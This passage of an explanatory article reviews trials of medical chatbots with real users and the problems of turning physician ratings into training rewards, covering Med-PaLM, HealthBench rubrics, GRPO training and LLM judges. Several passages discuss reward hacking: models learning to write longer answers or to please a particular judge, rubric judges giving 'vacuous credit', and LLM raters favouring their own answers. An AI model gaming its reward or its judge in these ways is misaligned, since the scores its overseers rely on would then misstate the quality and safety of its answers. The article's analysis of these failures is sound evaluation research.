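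The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a language model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and most chose a search engine or their own knowledge. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group. For each scenario, they chose a course of action and named the conditions that influenced their choice.

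The team also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The next table shows the percentage of cases in which each model succeeded.

| Result | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition when working alone | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Named a relevant condition in conversation with a participant | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
| Chose the best course of action when working alone | 64.7 | 48.8 | 55.5 |

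Participants who used the models chose the best course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about as often as the control group. They named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

Information was lost both from participant to model and from model to participant. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out details the model needed, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. This helps to explain why the models named a relevant condition about 26 percentage points less often, on average, in conversation than alone. The participants' own answers included a relevant condition less often still, by at least another 34 points, so the larger loss came after the model had already mentioned one.

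Participants had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than the models' full list. Physicians rating the models' messages could have noticed that most of the suggestions were irrelevant, but they could not have seen which ones the participant would believe.

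Bean and colleagues also tried two tests without human participants, and neither predicted these results well. They first scored the models on 236 MedQA exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while the people using it scored below 20%. They then had language models play the patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people, and they did poorly on different scenarios.

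The trial's participants were not ill, and someone with a real, frightening headache might put more effort into the conversation or think less clearly. The models date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether users would benefit. One researcher quoted in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* thinks models and users may eventually become sophisticated enough to close the gap. The Google study partly supports this, because a chatbot that asks questions can make up for incomplete first messages. But its main accuracy results concern the chatbot's list of diagnoses, not what users concluded from it, so they don't address the larger loss.

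### Newer trials

Chatbots have done better in a narrower role. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China. Patients in two of the three groups described their symptoms to a chatbot before seeing a specialist, who received a report of the conversation. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who used the chatbot without staff help and 4.41 minutes for those who didn't use it. The patients who used it without help also found it easier to communicate with the doctor (3.99 against 3.44 out of 5), but patients knew whether they had used the chatbot, which may have affected their ratings. Specialists rated the chatbot reports much more useful than the control group's reports, but those gave only the patient's age and sex.

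In this trial a specialist, rather than the patient, interpreted the chatbot's output, so the trial avoided the step where the Oxford participants had the most trouble. Shorter consultations help in a crowded hospital, but they don't show that patients got better treatment.

*A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports another trial, in which 2,113 people in China consulted the same chatbot, half of them after short lessons on how to use it. Evaluators then judged from the conversations how well each person understood their own health needs. The average score was 2.95 with the lessons and 2.34 without. A chatbot's benefit therefore depends partly on what its users know, which ratings of its answers to fixed questions do not measure.

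An answer's effect on readers may also fade. TechTarget reports that University of Pennsylvania researchers ran a trial comparing a GPT-4o chatbot with standard public health materials on the HPV vaccine. At first, both raised parents' intention to vaccinate their children by about the same amount. After 45 days, more of the parents who had read the materials still intended to do so.

People who intend to vaccinate a child may not do it, and studies often measure only intentions. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* reviewed experiments on whether people would follow a chatbot's advice about their symptoms or seek care. Most of the evidence was what people said they would do, and researchers had seldom observed whether people followed through.

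## Can the ratings be combined into one score or a training reward?

The ratings can be combined into one score, but someone must first decide how many omissions are as bad as one false statement, and that choice can change which source scores highest. The Med-PaLM papers report each axis separately, give no combined score and describe no training on the ratings. Later researchers have trained medical models on combined scores, which worked better when each question had its own criteria than when all questions shared one general list.

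### How Google trained the two models

Both models learned from example answers. For Med-PaLM, five physicians in the US and UK wrote answers to questions from the three consumer datasets. They then discarded the examples they thought unsuitable, usually because they felt unable to write an ideal answer. Singhal and colleagues report in the preprint that this left 40 examples.

The team left Flan-PaLM's 540 billion parameters unchanged, since retraining them all would have taken a lot of computing power and many more examples. Instead, they trained a soft prompt, a short sequence of numbers placed before the written instructions. They adjusted these numbers until the model became more likely to produce answers like the physicians'.

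For Med-PaLM 2, Singhal and colleagues trained the model itself on 193,000 exam questions and 64 consumer questions, all with answers. They chose the proportions by experiment, and the consumer examples made up a quarter of the training mixture. Each consumer example therefore appeared about 1,900 times as often as a question from MedMCQA, the larger of the two exam datasets. The style of those 64 answers probably strongly influenced how Med-PaLM 2 wrote.

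### Why a reward has to be one number

A reward is a number that scores a model's output, and training adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer gets a reward. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

Twelve separate ratings don't show which answers are above average overall. If one answer omits less and another contains fewer mistakes, training still has to favour one of them. Either a single score or a ranking determines which one.

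In the Med-PaLM 2 preprint, Singhal and colleagues value rating answers on separate axes because doing so reveals such trade-offs. They add that the best length for an answer may depend on facts about the reader that the question doesn't mention. A reward with fixed weights would make the same trade-off for every reader.

### The weights can decide the winner

The simplest way to combine the axes is a weighted sum. It multiplies the percentage of a source's answers with each fault by a weight, then adds the results, so a lower total is better. The table applies this to two faults, using the percentages from the independent ratings. The calculations are not from the Med-PaLM papers.

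| Sources compared | Wrong content (%) | Missing content (%) | Weights that reverse the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM and Med-PaLM, all faults | 16.1 and 18.7 | 47.6 and 15.3 | Flan-PaLM wins if wrong content counts over 12.4 times as much |
| Flan-PaLM and Med-PaLM, faults of great clinical significance | 8.3 and 10.7 | 19.6 and 6.4 | Flan-PaLM wins if wrong content counts over 5.5 times as much |
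| Med-PaLM 2 and physicians, all faults | 10.0 and 2.9 | 11.9 and 12.9 | Med-PaLM 2 wins if missing content counts over 7.1 times as much |

In the first row, Med-PaLM has 2.6 points more wrong content than Flan-PaLM and 32.3 points less missing content, so the two models would tie if wrong content counted 12.4 times as much as missing content (32.3 / 2.6). Few people would weight wrong content that heavily when many of the faults are trivial. A weight of 5.5 is easier to defend for serious faults, since a wrong dose could well be worse than several missing warnings.

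These thresholds are much less precise than they look. The 2.6-point rise in wrong content has a sampling margin of about 9 points. A weight of only 2.8 would put Flan-PaLM ahead if the true rise were 11.6 points, but no weight would if there were no rise. Neither difference between Med-PaLM 2 and physicians is statistically significant, so choosing between them may not involve a trade-off.

Giving every axis the same weight doesn't avoid the problem. The average of the twelve top-category shares from the second study is 95.3% for physicians, 94.7% for Med-PaLM 2 and 91.3% for Med-PaLM. Physicians come first by about half a point, although Med-PaLM 2 beat them on eight of nine axes in the side-by-side comparison.

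But weighting the twelve axes equally is still a choice. Six of them concern comprehension, recall and reasoning, so these make up half the average, while the two harm axes make up a sixth. A false statement can also lower an answer's marks for incorrect recall, inappropriate content and consensus, while a harmless omission may lower its mark on only one axis.

### Combining severity with likelihood, or setting a minimum

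Multiplying the severity of harm by its probability seems more natural than adding the two. The product is the expected harm, meaning the average damage per reader, and it puts common mild harms and rare fatal ones on the same scale.

Combining the ratings into one score requires knowing how much worse each level of harm is than the one before. The Med-PaLM form only puts the levels in order, from no harm to death. Suppose that advice to take ibuprofen on an empty stomach gives 1 reader in 20 mild stomach pain, and that an answer omitting a drug interaction kills 1 reader in 10,000. If mild harm counts as 1 and death as 4, the ibuprofen advice scores as 125 times worse. The omission scores as worse only if death counts more than 500 times as much as stomach pain.

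A researcher would also have to multiply each answer's severity and likelihood ratings before averaging. Readers can't do this because the papers publish the two sets of results separately.

Another option is to set a minimum standard for harm and consider the other axes only for answers that meet it. Correct details could then never make up for a dangerous dose. But the outcome would depend heavily on the harm ratings, which vary between physicians.

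For example, physicians reported possible harm in 28 of their 420 ratings of Med-PaLM 2's answers to the 140 questions. If one physician's objection is enough to reject an answer, between 10 and 28 answers fail, depending on how often physicians objected to the same answer. If at least two of the three physicians rating an answer must object, between 0 and 14 fail. A strict standard also favours cautious answers. A reply that only tells the reader to see a doctor would usually pass, so the other axes would need enough weight to give it a low score.

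### What would a model learn from these ratings?

Most of Med-PaLM 2's ratings were in the top category, so a reward based on them would often fail to distinguish between answers. Suppose the model writes 16 answers to a question and each has a 97.1% chance of a "no bias" mark, independently of the others. For 62% of questions, all 16 answers would get the same mark, so the bias rating could not be used to rank them. In most of the remaining cases, only one answer would be marked as biased, and physicians seldom agree about which answers are biased.

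On missing content, 88.1% of ratings were in the top category, so all 16 answers would get the same mark for only 13% of questions. Omissions would therefore affect training far more often than bias would, even if the two axes had equal weights. Answers to the same question tend to be similar, so the actual share of questions with identical marks would probably be higher on both axes.

Overlap between axes would also distort training, because a model could earn credit on several axes for avoiding one false statement. Researchers could compensate by giving overlapping axes less weight.

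Pairwise ratings avoid the ceiling but reflect raters' preference for length. Researchers often use such ratings to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts which answer a rater would choose. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, warn that reward models tend to pick up superficial features such as length and formatting. Med-PaLM 2's answers were usually longer than physicians' answers, and raters usually preferred them, so a reward model could predict many of the choices from length alone. A medical model trained on its scores would learn to write longer answers, whether or not the extra text was useful.

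### Criteria for each question

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, has physicians decide what matters in each case. They wrote about 48,000 criteria for 5,000 health conversations, or nearly ten per conversation. A list of such criteria is often called a rubric.

Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points, and a language model judges whether a response meets it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the formula for one conversation:

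score = points from all criteria met / total positive points available

Meeting a negative criterion, such as one for dangerous advice, subtracts points from the numerator, so a very bad response can score below zero. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), the overall score is the average across conversations, limited to between 0 and 1. Every conversation counts equally, however many criteria it has.

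The next table shows how this could work for the question about untreated listeria. The criteria and points are invented for illustration.

| Criterion | Points | Physician's answer | Med-PaLM's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that infection in pregnancy can harm the baby | 8 | No | No |
| Names a severe complication, such as meningitis | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains that most mild infections pass without treatment | 4 | Yes | No |
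| Claims that nobody needs treatment | −6 | No | No |
| Score | | 9/17 = 53% | 5/17 = 29% |

Unlike the Med-PaLM form, these criteria include a warning about pregnancy, so the judge knows to look for one. But if the physician who wrote the criteria had forgotten pregnancy, no answer would lose points for leaving out the warning.

A high score doesn't guarantee safety either. An answer that earned all 17 positive points but also claimed that nobody needs treatment would score 11/17, or 65%. To rule this out, HealthBench would need a minimum standard as well as penalties.

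The criteria also favour completeness. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* classifies 76.1% of them as rewarding the presence of something and 22.5% as rewarding its absence. This imbalance is understandable, because a physician can list what a good answer should contain but can't anticipate every false statement. However, it gives a longer answer more chances to gain points than to lose them.

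Google researchers also used yes/no questions in *A Scalable Framework for Evaluating Health Language Models* (2025). Narrow questions should leave raters less room to differ in strictness. For example, two physicians are more likely to agree about whether an answer mentions pregnancy than about whether it "omits anything it shouldn't".

### Training on the criteria

Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI used such criteria as a training reward. They collected about 20,000 medical questions with reference answers, and GPT-4o wrote an average of 7.5 criteria for each question.

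One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (a unit of chemical quantity), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. Separate criteria require the formula, the smaller dose and the reason for it. A response that used the formula correctly but recommended all 780 would get credit for the calculation but lose credit for the advice.

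The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GRPO. It wrote 16 responses to each question, and GPT-4o mini judged them. They compared several ways of calculating the reward:

- **Weighted sum:** The judge checks each criterion separately. Essential criteria count 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a listed mistake counts 0.9.
- **Guided overall score:** The judge sees all the criteria and gives the response one score from 1 to 10.
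- **Unguided overall score:** The judge gives a score from 1 to 10 without any criteria.
- **Generic criteria:** The judge checks every response for the same four qualities, which are correctness, completeness, conciseness and practical usefulness.

Training on the guided overall score worked best. On HealthBench, the resulting model scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on unguided scores. The weighted sum was easier to interpret but performed somewhat worse.

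The generic criteria did worse than the question-specific ones. Gunjal and colleagues say this is because the generic criteria missed what each question required. This is the closest evidence on how the Med-PaLM axes would work as a reward, since the axes are also the same for every question. The evidence is indirect because the four generic criteria are cruder than the twelve axes, and the judge was a small language model rather than a physician.

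In another experiment, the team trained models on part of HealthBench and tested them on 1,000 other conversations.

| What the model learned from | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4 |
| Unguided overall scores | 23.9 |
| Overall scores based on a comparison with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Scores guided by a model's criteria, written without a reference answer | 32.0 |
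| Scores guided by physicians' criteria | 34.8 |
| Scores guided by a model's criteria, written from a reference answer | 35.9 |

Imitating expert answers, the method most like Google's for the Med-PaLM models, came last. But the test consists of criteria, which favors models trained to satisfy criteria. In the main experiment, GPT-4o mini also judged answers in both training and testing, so the trained model could have scored higher by learning which answers GPT-4o mini rates highly. A separate model trained on science questions improved by up to 7% on a multiple-choice exam, which suggests that training on criteria teaches more than how to get high ratings from a judge.

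The importance labels made little difference. Models scored 37.2% with them and 38.8% without them. The weights decided the winner in the earlier examples, but reversing the comparison between Flan-PaLM and Med-PaLM takes weights that differ by a factor of 12, and the labels in the weighted sum differ by a factor of about three at most. Specific criteria for the same question may also tend to favour the same response, which would make the weights matter less.

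Removing the criteria about mistakes made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that predicting the most important mistakes is hard for a language model without human expertise. If so, this kind of reward may reduce omissions more than false statements, much as tuning did for Med-PaLM.

The judge can also give a response a high score on a criterion when the response lacks the information that criterion requires. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes this as "vacuous credit". In its tests, the high score could remain even after the researchers deleted the required information from the response. Correcting one such error could change whether training made the response more or less likely. Adding explicit checks for the required information and adapting the criteria during training gave consistently better results on medical tasks than fixed criteria.

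*Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) tests one alternative to a single combined score, using 4,000 HealthBench examples for training and the other 1,000 for evaluation.

### Can language models replace physician raters?

Physicians are too slow and expensive to provide rewards directly. Gunjal and colleagues' training settings imply that the judge scored at least 28,800 responses in one run. Doctors in the Rwandan study earned US$9.17 per answer. At that rate, having one physician rate each response would cost more than US$260,000.

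Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, tested how closely language models match physicians' judgments. They took 3,800 fill-in-the-gap questions from flashcards that German medical students use, and had five language models answer each one. Ten physicians marked the 19,000 answers as correct or incorrect, or declined to judge. All ten rated the answers to 200 of the questions. For the remaining questions, two physicians rated each answer, and a third was brought in when they disagreed. Nine language models then rated all the answers under the same instructions.

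Physicians in the German study gave the same mark in 84.1% of comparisons, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.61. Their agreement was 0.68 on a measure equivalent to Randolph's kappa, while most of the Med-PaLM 2 axes exceeded 0.8. However, the German study included far more wrong answers.

The best automated rater, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the physicians almost as well as they agreed with each other. Its kappa with the physicians' majority verdict was 0.69, while each physician's kappa with the majority of the other nine averaged 0.71. The weakest rater, the much smaller Gemma 3 4B, had a kappa of 0.33. Combining the votes of five models gave almost exactly the same agreement as Gemini 3 Flash alone.

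Five of the automated raters had also answered the questions, so the researchers could test whether models rated their own answers more favourably. Four of the five marked their own answers correct 8 to 16 percentage points more often than models from other families did. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, did so 4 points less often. In five of six comparisons, raters also marked answers from another model in their own family correct more often.

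Philipp and colleagues call this evaluator bias, but their measure doesn't separate favouritism from general leniency. A model that rated all answers generously would also appear to favour its own. Shared errors could contribute too, since a model that makes an error when writing an answer will probably make the same error when rating it. The cause may not matter much for training, because training will reinforce a model's mistakes if they receive a high reward.

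The automated raters also rarely declined to judge. The median physician declined to judge 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine models declined at most about 0.5% of the time, and the two that agreed best with the physicians never did. A system that relied on the models to refer difficult cases to a physician would refer almost none.

Most of the answers to the German questions were single words or short medical terms, and the raters could see a reference answer. Judging whether a seven-sentence reply about listeria omits something important is much harder, so agreement on the German questions doesn't show that a language model could reproduce physicians' ratings of harm, bias or missing content.
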